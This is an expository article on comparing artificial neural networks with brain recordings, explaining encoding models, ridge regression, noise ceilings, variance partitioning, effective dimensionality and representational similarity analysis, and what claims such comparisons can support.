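# Explaining Brains with Neural Networks When Neither Is Understood

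## The two systems and the claims made about their likeness

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, by adjusting a very large set of numbers until their answers are correct. Neuroscientists have used them as models of the brain for decades, and the practice spread quickly in the 2010s, after deep learning made networks much better at such tasks. Researchers typically show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or a monkey, record the activity inside each, and measure how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. The match is often good, and researchers have concluded that the network and the brain represent the world in similar ways, or even that they work in similar ways.

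Nobody understands brains or neural networks very well. We learn something about an unknown mechanism when it matches a known one, but it is less clear what we learn when two unknown mechanisms match. That depends a good deal on exactly what the researcher claims.

### Networks, layers and activations

The building block of a network is the unit, a loose imitation of a neuron. In the common type, as Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe it, the unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

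a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and a is the unit's *activation*, the number it outputs. One common choice of f keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With this f, a unit with inputs 2 and 4, weights 1 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.5 has an activation of 1.5. If the second input is 12 instead, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is zero.

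Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer takes in the stimulus, such as the pixels of an image or a numerical code for words. Each later layer takes in the activations of the one before, and the last gives the answer. A network is deep if it has more than one layer between input and output. Without the nonlinear function, every unit's activation would be a weighted sum of the input, so extra layers would add nothing.

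Training starts from random weights. The program computes how wrong the network's answers are on a small batch of examples and how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody decides what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to.

A layer's activations for one stimulus form a list of numbers, which researchers compare with brain data. A top layer with 1,250 units, for example, turns each photograph into 1,250 numbers. In both brains and networks, the pattern of activity that carries information about an input is called the system's *representation* of that input. The word usually also implies that later stages of the system use the information, which comparing recordings does not by itself test.

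### What the recordings measure and miss

Most of the human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve signals. Working neurons draw oxygen from the blood, but nearby vessels widen and more than replace it, so oxygenation usually rises, as *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* explains. The response lags the neural activity by a few seconds, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*.

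A *voxel* is the smallest volume of tissue for which the scanner gives a separate reading. A voxel of about a cubic millimetre represents roughly one to two million neurons and other cells, according to an estimate in *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. A scan of the whole brain takes one to four seconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2024), and a person can read several words in that time. But the scans give researchers a detailed map of the entire brain without surgery.

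A better scanner would not fix all of these problems. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) traces the limits to the brain's own circuitry. Inhibition can use energy just as excitation does, so the signal from a region may rise while its output stays flat or falls. It is also hard to tell from the signal whether activity reflects input from the senses or feedback from higher areas. In experiments that combined scanning with electrical recording, blood responses were sometimes strong even when the neurons fired no spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which they signal to one another. A network that predicts a voxel's response therefore predicts something like the combined energy use of a million cells, and only indirectly the signals they send.

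According to Logothetis, an electrode in brain tissue picks up spikes from single cells right next to its tip, the pooled spiking of small populations within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres, and slower currents from the connections between cells out to about 3 millimetres. These recordings have excellent timing, but they cover only the few places where an electrode sits, and most come from animals. The main human counterpart is electrocorticography (ECoG), in which surgeons lay electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain where they are medically needed, usually because of epilepsy. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) requires no surgery and uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields that neural currents produce. It tracks the timing of brain activity closely but locates the activity poorly.

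### Two kinds of opacity

The brain is hard to understand partly because we have too little data about it. By Logothetis's figures, the human cortex has on the order of 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹³ connections, but a good monkey study may record from only a few hundred sites.

There is no such shortage with a network. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, compute every activation for any input, change a connection and run it again. But people lack a description of how the network works that is shorter than the weights themselves. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) quotes Gao and Ganguli's 2015 observation that we know a network's full wiring, the behaviour of each unit, the learning rule and the entire training history, and yet a meaningful understanding "still eludes us".

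In a review summarised by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit (2019), Kietzmann, McClure and Kriegeskorte dispute the label "black box" because a network's properties result from four things the researcher controls directly: the inputs, the architecture, the objective and the learning algorithm. That is true, and useful for experiments, but a researcher can know all four and still not fully know what the trained network does. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, seems to have the most sensible position, that a thing is a black box only relative to a question. A network is completely transparent to someone who asks which mathematical function it computes, but it may be opaque to someone who asks which features of a sound it relies on, and better tools can make it less so.

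### How the practice began

Predicting brain activity from features of a stimulus is older than deep learning. In 2008, for instance, Mitchell and colleagues predicted fMRI responses to words from how often words occur together in text. In vision, researchers had decent models of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, whose cells respond roughly like edge detectors. They had much less success further along the ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition, especially with V4 and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex at the top.

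For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques viewing 5,760 images of objects. The objects came from eight categories and appeared at varied positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. The team then ran thousands of candidate networks on the same images. Networks that were better at categorising the objects also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks the team had optimised for categorisation.

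They next built a stronger network, choosing its settings for recognition performance on a separate set of images. They used the brain recordings only in the last step, when they fitted a weighted sum of the network's activations to each recording site. On images left out of that fit, the top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance (the part of a response that is not trial-to-trial noise) at the median IT site, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below it predicted V4 best, at 51.7%. To check whether category information alone would predict the responses as well, they also tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels. It predicted IT significantly worse than the network did, and V4 hardly at all.

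*STSBench*, a later paper on a neighbouring part of the visual system, calls this a landmark and says subsequent work showed that early layers of such networks predict V1, while later layers predict V4 and IT.

Similar tests of language models followed. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 models on three sets of human recordings: fMRI from people reading short passages, ECoG from patients reading sentences word by word, and fMRI from people listening to stories about five minutes long. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, a network trained to predict the next word of a text. It came close to 100% of the noise ceiling (the best score any model could reach, given how noisy the recordings are) on the first two sets and reached 32% on the stories. The near-100% result needs some care because the ceilings were low, at 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 for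 the three sets, compared with the 0.82 they cite for monkey IT. Even a score near the ceiling was therefore low in absolute terms. A later re-analysis gives further reason for caution and is covered in the section "When leakage and simple features produce the score".

### The black-box objection

Kay and Weiner (2017) made an early criticism in *Principles for models of neural information processing*. They called deep network models promising but asked what type of explanation the models provide, and thought that researchers needed to understand better how they work. Critics soon summarized the complaint by saying that modelling the brain with a deep network amounts to "replacing one black box with another".

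Thompson explains the reasoning with an example from hearing. Suppose we want to know whether some part of the auditory system codes the timing of a sound and its frequencies separately or jointly. Traditionally, we would build a model for each possibility and see which one fits the recordings better. We learn from the result because we designed the models and know what each one stands for. Now suppose we train a network to classify natural sounds, and its activations fit the recordings better than any of the hand-built models, as has actually happened. The network's features came from training, so nobody knows in advance what they stand for, and the question about timing and frequency is as open as before. The critic concludes that we now have two systems we do not understand instead of one.

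The objection is about how much we can learn about the brain from the score, not whether the score is accurate. Philosophers have replied to it. Crook and Kästner, for example, think the worry is unfounded in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. The section "Whether a model that predicts also explains" evaluates these replies.

### Five claims

People cite the same result to defend and attack quite different claims about how neural networks resemble brains. There are at least five such claims, which concern, from weakest to strongest, prediction, shared information, shared geometry, shared computation and explanation. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next.

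The *prediction claim* is that the network's activations, suitably weighted, predict the recorded response to new stimuli. The 48.5% for monkey IT is an example. The claim holds for that type of recording and stimulus and implies nothing about mechanism. Some researchers draw only this claim from the score. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* notes that many different networks fit brain data, so it uses prediction only to check that its network is sound and relies on other analyses to find out what the brain areas respond to.

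Prediction also runs in one direction. If a network holds a lot of information that a brain area lacks, the regression can give that information no weight. The *shared-information claim* is that whatever can be read out of one system can also be read out of the other. For example, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported that the latest networks of the time supported object categorisation as well as recordings from macaque IT did. The raw pixels of a photograph already contain everything needed to tell a chair from a face, so the claim only has content if "information" means information in a form that a simple readout, such as a weighted sum, can extract.

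Two systems could both separate chairs from faces and still arrange them differently. The *shared-geometry claim* is that they treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar and the same pairs as different. If two chairs evoke nearly the same pattern in IT while a chair and a face evoke very different ones, the same should hold in the network. Yamins and colleagues found a similarity close to the limit set by noise. However, they compared the geometries using the responses that the fitted regression predicted for the IT sites, so the fitting may already have pulled the network's arrangement towards the monkey's.

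The *shared-computation claim* is that the brain and the network get from stimulus to response by the same steps, or at least by solving the same problem. It goes well beyond the other three, since two programs can sort a list into the same order by entirely different procedures. Schrimpf and colleagues make such a claim. Across their 43 models, those better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, showed no such relation. They took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the human brain comprehends language. But they also report that GPT2-xl with random weights, before any training at prediction, still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, which complicates this interpretation.

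In vision, early network layers match early visual areas and late layers match late ones, which suggested that the brain builds up its representations in the same hierarchical way. To test whether accurate prediction requires a hierarchy, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues trained two networks directly on fMRI responses from areas V1 to V4 (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, 2023). The network that predicted all four areas jointly through a single chain of layers learned hierarchical representations. The other, which had a separate branch for each area, did not, and the team concluded that accurate prediction does not require a hierarchy. More generally, "A model can make good predictions about data and still be wrong," as the computational neuroscientist Tatiana Engel told Nautilus (*AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*,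 2022).

The last claim is the *explanation claim*, that the network explains why the brain responds as it does. Schrimpf and colleagues make this claim when they call their best models "computational explanations" of language processing from words to behaviour. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) argues that considering what a system is optimised for can help us understand why brains are built the way they are. The 2014 monkey study had already offered an explanation of this kind. On this account, IT responds as it does because evolution and development selected it for recognising objects, and V4 responds as it does because IT needs that input. This explanation could be right even if nobody could say what a single unit in the network detects. Yamins and colleagues acknowledge that vision scientists had traditionally looked for a different kind of explanation, one that explicitly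 describes the shapes that make a given cell fire.

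## How an encoding model is fitted and scored

The 48.5% for monkey IT and the near-ceiling scores for GPT2-xl both came from *encoding models*, which are regressions that predict brain responses from features of the stimuli, in this case a network's activations. The regression is fairly simple, but researchers make many choices when computing the score, and some of them change what it means.

### Lining up the network and the recording

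The person and the network first receive the same stimuli. With photographs, the data are easy to arrange because each photograph produces one list of activations in the chosen layer and one response in each voxel or at each electrode. The researcher puts the activations into a table X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and the brain responses into a table Y, with the same rows and a column for each voxel or electrode.

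Speech is harder because a language model produces activations for every word or piece of a word, three or four times a second, while the scanner delivers one reading every 1.5 to 2 seconds. Researchers therefore have to average the activations that fall within each reading, add them up, smooth them with a filter or keep only the last. *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) compared these options on three sets of brain recordings from people listening to stories, and keeping only the last gave consistently lower scores.

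The lag of the blood response also varies from voxel to voxel. The usual solution is to add delayed copies of the activations to each row of X, so that the regression can find the best mixture of delays for each voxel. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, illustrate this with delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. With five copies, a layer of 1,250 units takes up 6,250 columns of X.

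Laboratories differ on all of this. Binhuraib and colleagues list the settings of four well-known language studies, which used zero, four, six and eight delays and three different kinds of pooling. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky, even when the papers used the same network.

### Ridge regression

The regression looks for a table of weights W such that XW, the weighted sums of the activations, comes close to Y. Most researchers use *ridge regression*, which picks the W that minimises

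‖Y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number α that sets how strongly large weights are penalized. When α is zero, this is ordinary least squares.

The penalty is there because a layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli. With 1,250 weights per voxel and 300 sentences, many sets of weights will usually reproduce the 300 responses perfectly, noise included, and most will poorly predict the response to a new sentence. The penalty favours the solution with small weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that this amounts to assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

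Ridge regression can easily use whatever varies a lot in the layer, but it mostly ignores what varies little. We can describe the layer by its principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of units along which its activations vary. If the squared activations along a component add up to d, ridge regression multiplies that component's least-squares weight by d/(d + α). With α = 100, a component with d = 900 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with d = 25 keeps 20%.

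Researchers usually choose α by trying several values on part of the fitting data, often separately for each voxel. They then use the weights to predict responses to stimuli left out of the fit, and compare the predictions with the recorded responses. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted on 80% of the stimuli and tested on the other 20%, doing this five times with a different fifth held out each time. To get the *brain score*, they took the median correlation over each participant's voxels, then the median over participants, and divided by the noise ceiling. They reported the best-scoring layer of each network, and checked separately on held-out data that this choice did not drive the results.

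How researchers pick the held-out data matters a great deal, as the section "When leakage and simple features produce the score" explains, and it limits what they can claim. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish between predicting new recordings of the same stimuli, predicting responses to new stimuli of the same kind, and predicting responses to a different kind of stimulus. If a network passes on new photographs of objects, researchers can make a claim about photographs of objects, but perhaps not about drawings or films.

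### What the weights are free to do

The weights can select units, by giving the others a weight near zero, and can rescale or mix them. Mixing has the largest consequences. For example, a voxel's response might be the amount of "face" in a picture plus half the amount of "scene". The layer might have no separate face or scene units, only a unit A that outputs face plus scene and a unit B that outputs face minus scene. The regression would still predict the voxel's response perfectly, as 0.75A + 0.25B, although neither unit behaves like the voxel.

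Voxels pool many cells and electrodes sample only a few, so we should not expect one unit to correspond to one measurement. This is a good reason to allow fitted weights, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas treat as a stand-in for the sampling and averaging that happen when we measure a brain. A stricter method could give each unit a single weight for all voxels, or allow no fitting at all, like the method in the next section.

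But this freedom also means that a different network, with one unit for faces and one for scenes, could predict the voxel just as well as A and B do. So we cannot infer from the score which set of features the brain uses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use Diedrichsen's term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of taking a model's success as evidence for its particular features. The ridge penalty narrows the set of equivalent models, since it favours features that vary a lot, but infinitely many remain.

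Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the weights are informative. Dupré la Tour and colleagues use them to measure how much each feature matters to a voxel and draw maps from them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a unit's weight depends on which other units are in the regression, because weight can be divided among units with overlapping signals or shift from one to another. The maps seem most useful when people have labelled the features by hand, as with the object categories in the films that Dupré la Tour and colleagues use. We learn little from a large weight on a unit in a trained network if nobody knows what that unit responds to.

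A good score therefore shows at most that the information needed to predict the voxel is linearly available in the layer, meaning a weighted sum can extract it. The prediction may use only a tiny part of the layer. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that, across six language models and three sets of recordings, 1–3% of a layer's dimensions were enough to recover the full score.

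Running the regression backwards as well can catch this. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) also predicts each network unit from the recorded neurons, and combines the forward score F and the reverse score R as 2FR/(F + R). A network with F = 0.5 and R = 0.1 scores 0.17. However, a low reverse score is ambiguous, because the information needed to predict the network's units might be in neurons that weren't recorded.

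### Correlation, variance and the noise ceiling

Two measures of accuracy are common. If y is the recorded response to each held-out stimulus, p the prediction, and ȳ and p̄ their averages, then Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

and the out-of-sample R², the share of the variance in new responses that the predictions explain, is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

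Unlike correlation (r), R² depends on the scale of the predictions. If the true responses are −1, 0 and 1 and the model predicts −2, 0 and 2, r is 1 but R² is 0. R² is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average response every time. When the predictions have the right scale and average, R² equals r squared.

Neither number can reach 1 on real data, because a brain's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next. This variability sets a *noise ceiling*, which researchers estimate by presenting the stimuli several times, splitting the repetitions into two halves, averaging the responses within each half, and correlating the two averages across stimuli.

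Suppose the halves correlate at 0.25. Then a quarter of the variance in each half is repeatable signal, and the rest is noise. If the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 3. Averaging the two halves leaves the signal variance unchanged and cuts the noise variance to 1.5, so the signal now makes up 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 of the total. The averaged response therefore has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of its variance is explainable. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), gives the same answer, where ρ is the correlation between the halves.

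Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the averaged response at 0.5. If the predictions are on the right scale, the model explains 0.5² = 25% of the measured variance. Only 40% of that variance is explainable, so the model explains 0.25/0.4 = 62.5% of the explainable variance.

The 0.4 is a limit on variance, and the limit on correlation is its square root, about 0.63. Dividing the correlation of 0.5 by 0.4 gives an impossible 125%. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), citing van Bree and colleagues (2025), report in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers often confuse the two limits. Published formulas add to the confusion, since *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* gives 2ρ/(1 + ρ) as the split-half ceiling, while Maier and colleagues take its square root. Percentages can mislead in a similar way,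 because Schrimpf and colleagues divide one correlation by another. GPT2-xl's 32% on the stories therefore corresponds to only about 10% of the explainable variance.

The ceiling is also an estimate, and Maier and colleagues found that the usual estimates tend to be too low, which makes models look better than they are. They derived formulas for the common methods and checked them against simulated recordings and real fMRI and EEG data (EEG measures electrical activity at the scalp). The estimates are too low mainly when the repetitions come from different people, or from sessions in which one person responded differently. The methods count those differences as noise, although a model fitted to each person separately could predict them.

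Schrimpf and colleagues estimated their ceilings by predicting one participant from the others and extrapolating to an infinite number of participants. According to Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, this extrapolation can also come out too low, which may be why published scores often exceed the ceiling. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by that bound, capped at 1. On the passages that people read, where the ceiling was 0.32, GPT2-xl's "nearly 100%" would become something like "between 0.32 and 1".

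### What a perfect score would leave open

Even if the ceiling is exactly right and a network reaches it, we would still not know what the brain area represents. Explainable variance is the variance in responses that repeats when researchers present the same stimuli again, so it depends on which stimuli they chose. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the example of an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look exactly like a response to ripeness. A model of ripeness could then explain 100% of the explainable variance in an area that responds only to colour. The researchers would need ripe green apples to distinguish the two.

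Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for a representation into four kinds. A response may carry information about a feature (sensitivity), vary mostly when that feature varies (specificity), stay the same when other features change (invariance), and make the information available to later processing and behaviour (functionality). A high encoding score can provide evidence about the first three if the stimuli separate the relevant features, but not about functionality.

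The score also does not establish how the brain computes the response. The regression predicts the response from the layer's activations, regardless of how the network computed them. If we replaced the earlier layers with a lookup table that gave the same activations for each stimulus, the score would not change.

Conversely, networks that do the same thing can get different scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for changing a network's weights without changing its input–output behaviour. Applied to the top vision network on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard of such models, the method changed the network's score for monkey IT about as much as switching architectures would. The scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed. The section "Whether the methods can recognise the right model" discusses what such findings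 mean for ranking models.

A small part of the response can also dominate a single accuracy score. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks the responses of human visual areas into dimensions and measures how well a network, or another person's brain, recovers each one. Three dimensions carried 88.6% of the weight on average. The paper also compares 29 pairs of networks, each a trained and an untrained version of the same architecture. In 23 pairs, the gap in average recovery between the two versions was larger than the gap in 90% of the pairs of human brains with about equal prediction accuracy.

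### Variance partitioning

A common worry is that a network predicts the brain because its activations include something simple, such as sentence length or picture brightness. *Variance partitioning* tests this by fitting one regression on the simple features, one on the network's activations, and one on both.

Suppose the simple features alone reach an R² of 0.08, the network alone 0.10, and both together 0.11. Adding the network to the simple features raises R² by 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03, the variance that only the network explains. Adding the simple features to the network raises it by 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01, the variance that only the simple features explain. Either can explain the remaining 0.07. The simple features therefore account for 0.07 of the network's 0.10, or 70%, which a paper that reported only the 0.10 would not show.

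Dupré la Tour and colleagues show the effect on recordings from people watching silent film clips. They described the clips by the categories of object and action in them and, separately, by "motion energy", a measure of local movement and contrast. The category features alone predicted responses in high-level visual areas, as expected, but also in early visual areas, where there was no obvious reason to expect this. When the team fitted both sets of features together, the categories predicted responses only in the high-level areas, and motion energy predicted those in early and motion-sensitive areas. The categories had predicted early visual responses when fitted alone because what is in a scene is correlated with how it moves.

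For the joint fit they used *banded ridge regression*, which gives each set of features its own penalty. A network may contribute thousands of columns and the simple features three or four. Under one shared penalty, the regression may shrink those few useful columns too much and attribute to the network variance that the simple features could have explained.

The subtraction also works properly only with variance. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* instead subtracts the r of a model that lacks a family of features from the r of the full model. This is a reasonable way to rank families, but the differences are not shares of a total. In the example above, the three values of r would be about 0.28, 0.32 and 0.33, and the same calculation would give the simple features about 84% of the network's score instead of 70%.

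The shared 0.07 is the hardest part to interpret. The brain area may respond to the simple features, or it may respond to something complex that happens to correlate with them, in which case subtracting the 0.07 would understate the network's contribution. Regression can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers need stimuli in which the simple and complex features vary independently. Overlap between sets of features causes another problem. If two speech networks carry the same information, removing either one from the regression doesn't lower the score, so neither appears to contribute anything of its own.

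### Why dimensionality affects the score

Suppose one network gets a higher score than another, even after such controls. This may be because it is more like the brain, or because it gives the regression more to work with. The sheer number of units doesn't seem to be what counts. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) found no significant correlation between the number of features in a layer and its score for monkey IT, and only a modest one for V4. But a thousand units that all rise and fall together are really one feature. A better measure is the *effective dimensionality*,

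ED = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal component. With three units, ED is 3 if the variance is spread equally over three components and 1 if it all lies along one. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, used 10,000 natural images to measure effective dimensionality (ED) in 568 layers of networks trained in different ways or not trained at all. They then used each layer to predict the responses of 168 sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT). Layers with higher ED predicted better, and the relationship was strong. It held among layers at the same depth, which have the same number of units, and among untrained networks alone. It also held in human fMRI data, but not in monkey V1.

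Elmoznino and Bonner see this as a sign that rich representations make better models of the visual cortex, but their simulations also support another explanation. If a network's activations vary in many independent directions, some weighted sum of them is likely to approximate the brain area's activity, even if the network is only loosely aligned with the brain. They say that high-dimensional networks should generally predict neural activity better even if the brain's own representations are low-dimensional. A network's score may therefore rise because it has more features to combine, without the network resembling the brain any more closely.

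Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how much of the score depends on what. They showed that the prediction error of ridge regression is a sum over the layer's principal components,

error = Σ aᵢeᵢ

Here aᵢ, the alignment, is the share of the brain response that lies along component i. The factor eᵢ measures the regression's remaining error along that component. It is proportional to 1/(pλᵢ + κ)², where p is the number of stimuli in the fit and κ depends on the penalty, p and all the variances. A network predicts the brain response well if the response lies mostly along components with large variance, because the regression needs few stimuli to learn those. The formula closely matched the measured errors for 516 layers and stages of 32 vision networks.

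On this account, dimensionality affects the score only through the λ's, so it cannot determine the score by itself, and in these data ED did not correlate well with the error. This conflicts less than it seems to with Elmoznino and Bonner's result, because they kept mostly to one family of architectures and averaged each feature over the image before computing ED, while Canatar and colleagues mixed very different architectures and did not average. Elmoznino and Bonner had already cautioned, in reply to another study that found no relationship, that ED values from different architectures are not comparable. Dimensionality seems to matter a good deal among similar networks but to predict the score poorly across dissimilar ones.

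Canatar and colleagues also found some evidence that training does more than add dimensions. They calculated the IT error that would result from combining the variances of a trained network with the alignments of an untrained version of it, and vice versa. The trained network's alignments gave the lower error with either set of variances, so its main directions were closer to those of IT.

However, the same total error can arise in different ways. One layer may miss 0.4 of the response along a single component, and another may miss 0.1 along each of four, yet both get the same score. The ranking of networks can also depend on the size of the experiment, because components with small variance contribute only once p is large, so a network that scores worse than another with 200 stimuli might score better with 5,000.

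### Two brain areas, one score

One network can also predict two brain areas equally well even if the areas do different things. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (Toneva, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the retina. A spot of light makes an on-centre cell fire more and an off-centre cell fire less. A model that includes the spot's brightness will predict both cells well, with a positive weight for the first and a negative weight for the second, but the two scores will not show this difference.

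They propose two further measurements. *Zone generalization* is the correlation between the predictions of a model fitted to one area and the recorded responses of the other. It would be strongly negative for the two retinal cells. *Zone residuals* are what remains of one area's responses after subtracting everything the other area's activity can predict. If these residuals are consistent from person to person, the stimulus must be driving something in the first area that the second lacks, whether or not the network's features include it. In simulations that varied how similarly two areas responded, zone generalization tracked the similarity, while the encoding score barely changed.

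The team then applied both measures to fMRI from 90 people who watched about an hour of short film clips and from 6 people who watched a full-length film. They used ELMo, an older language model, to represent the dialogue. It significantly predicted activity in 34 language-related regions in both datasets. These included the left posterior temporal region and the left angular gyrus, but ELMo's features affected the two differently. The left and right posterior temporal regions responded largely alike. The anterior and posterior parts of the left temporal lobe shared some of their response, but each also responded to something in the films that ELMo's features did not capture.

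These conclusions depend on cut-offs that the team took from its simulations, and the causal claims require that nothing else, such as head movement timed to the film, links the stimulus to the recording. But the pattern was the same in two groups of people watching different films in different scanners. Schrimpf and colleagues' brain score for language is a median over many voxels in regions like these, so GPT2-xl could predict two such regions equally well from quite different parts of its activations.

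## How representational similarity analysis compares two systems

Researchers use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) to test the shared-geometry claim, that two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar. Unlike an encoding model, RSA involves no fitted weights.

The main advantage is that researchers don't have to work out which unit corresponds to which voxel, which usually takes a separate set of data. The distance between the responses to two photographs is a single number in any system, so researchers can compare distances directly. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick".

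### From two sets of responses to one number

Researchers first show both systems the same n stimuli and record each system's response to each stimulus as a pattern, such as 1,250 activations in a network layer and 300 readings in a brain area. For each system, they then compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli and put the distances in a *dissimilarity matrix*, a table with one row and one column per stimulus. The diagonal contains only zeros, since each pattern is identical to itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances, or 4,186 for an experiment with 92 images. Finally, they list both systems' distances in the same order and correlate the two lists to get the RSA score.

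There are several ways to measure distance. The squared Euclidean distance between patterns x and y is

d² = Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²

where k runs over the units or voxels. Another common choice is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two patterns. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses this one. The choice can matter. If one picture evokes exactly twice the response of another in every voxel, the Euclidean distance between them may be large, but the correlation distance is zero.

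The final correlation ignores overall scale, so only relative distances count. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which could be similar even though São Paulo is far bigger.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the matrix as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasizes. The RSA score doesn't identify those distinctions, though. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity matrices of people and a vision network, and the team then had to compare individual dimensions to find out where the two agreed. (The section "Comparing the insides of AI systems with human concepts" discusses similarity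 judgments by people.)

### Rotation and stretching

We can picture each stimulus as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the cloud of points changes the activation of nearly every unit but leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, so RSA with Euclidean distance gives the same result. Stretching the cloud along one direction does affect the result, because it moves some pairs of points apart more than others. A linear encoding model is insensitive to both changes in the network, since its fitted weights can undo them.

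This difference can be dramatic. Take four items: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. System A has one unit that codes shape as 0 or 10 and another that codes colour as 0 or 1. System B codes shape as 0 or 1 and colour as 0 or 10. The six pairs of items then have these squared distances:

| The two items differ in | Number of pairs | Squared distance in A | Squared distance in B |
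|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| Colour only | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Both | 2 | 101 | 101 |

The two lists of six distances correlate at about −0.48, so according to RSA, A and B are less similar than two unrelated systems would be. Yet multiplying A's shape unit by 0.1 and its colour unit by 10 turns A exactly into B, and the reverse scaling turns B into A. An encoding model without a penalty would therefore predict either system perfectly from the other.

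Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. The encoding model shows that the same information is linearly available in both systems, while RSA shows that the same distinctions are not equally prominent in both. A paper reporting that a network predicts a brain area well therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with one reporting that their geometries differ.

The ridge penalty makes encoding models somewhat sensitive to stretching, because it shrinks the weights of features that vary little. With α = 1, it would halve the weight for colour in A but barely change the weight for shape. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that linear regression, which lacks this penalty, is unaffected by linear changes to the predicting system but not by linear changes to the system it predicts. For example,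 if researchers add up the explained variance over all voxels, voxels with large variance count for more.

Kornblith and colleagues begin with the argument for a measure of similarity that ignores stretching. If a layer's activations go through an invertible linear map, the next layer can undo the map with its own weights, and the network's output stays the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a related point about brains, that a downstream neuron with enough inputs could read out any linearly decodable information. From that point of view, colour is as available in A as shape is.

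One reply is that neurons are noisy. If each unit in A has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a readout that uses the best threshold would almost never mistake the shape but would get the colour right only about 69% of the time. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that if researchers first transform the responses so that the noise is equal in all directions, the distances capture what information any linear readout could use. This transformation would make the two geometries identical if A's noise were ten times larger for shape than for colour and B's were the reverse. So whether the stretching matters for a readout depends on the noise, which the averaged responses alone do not show.

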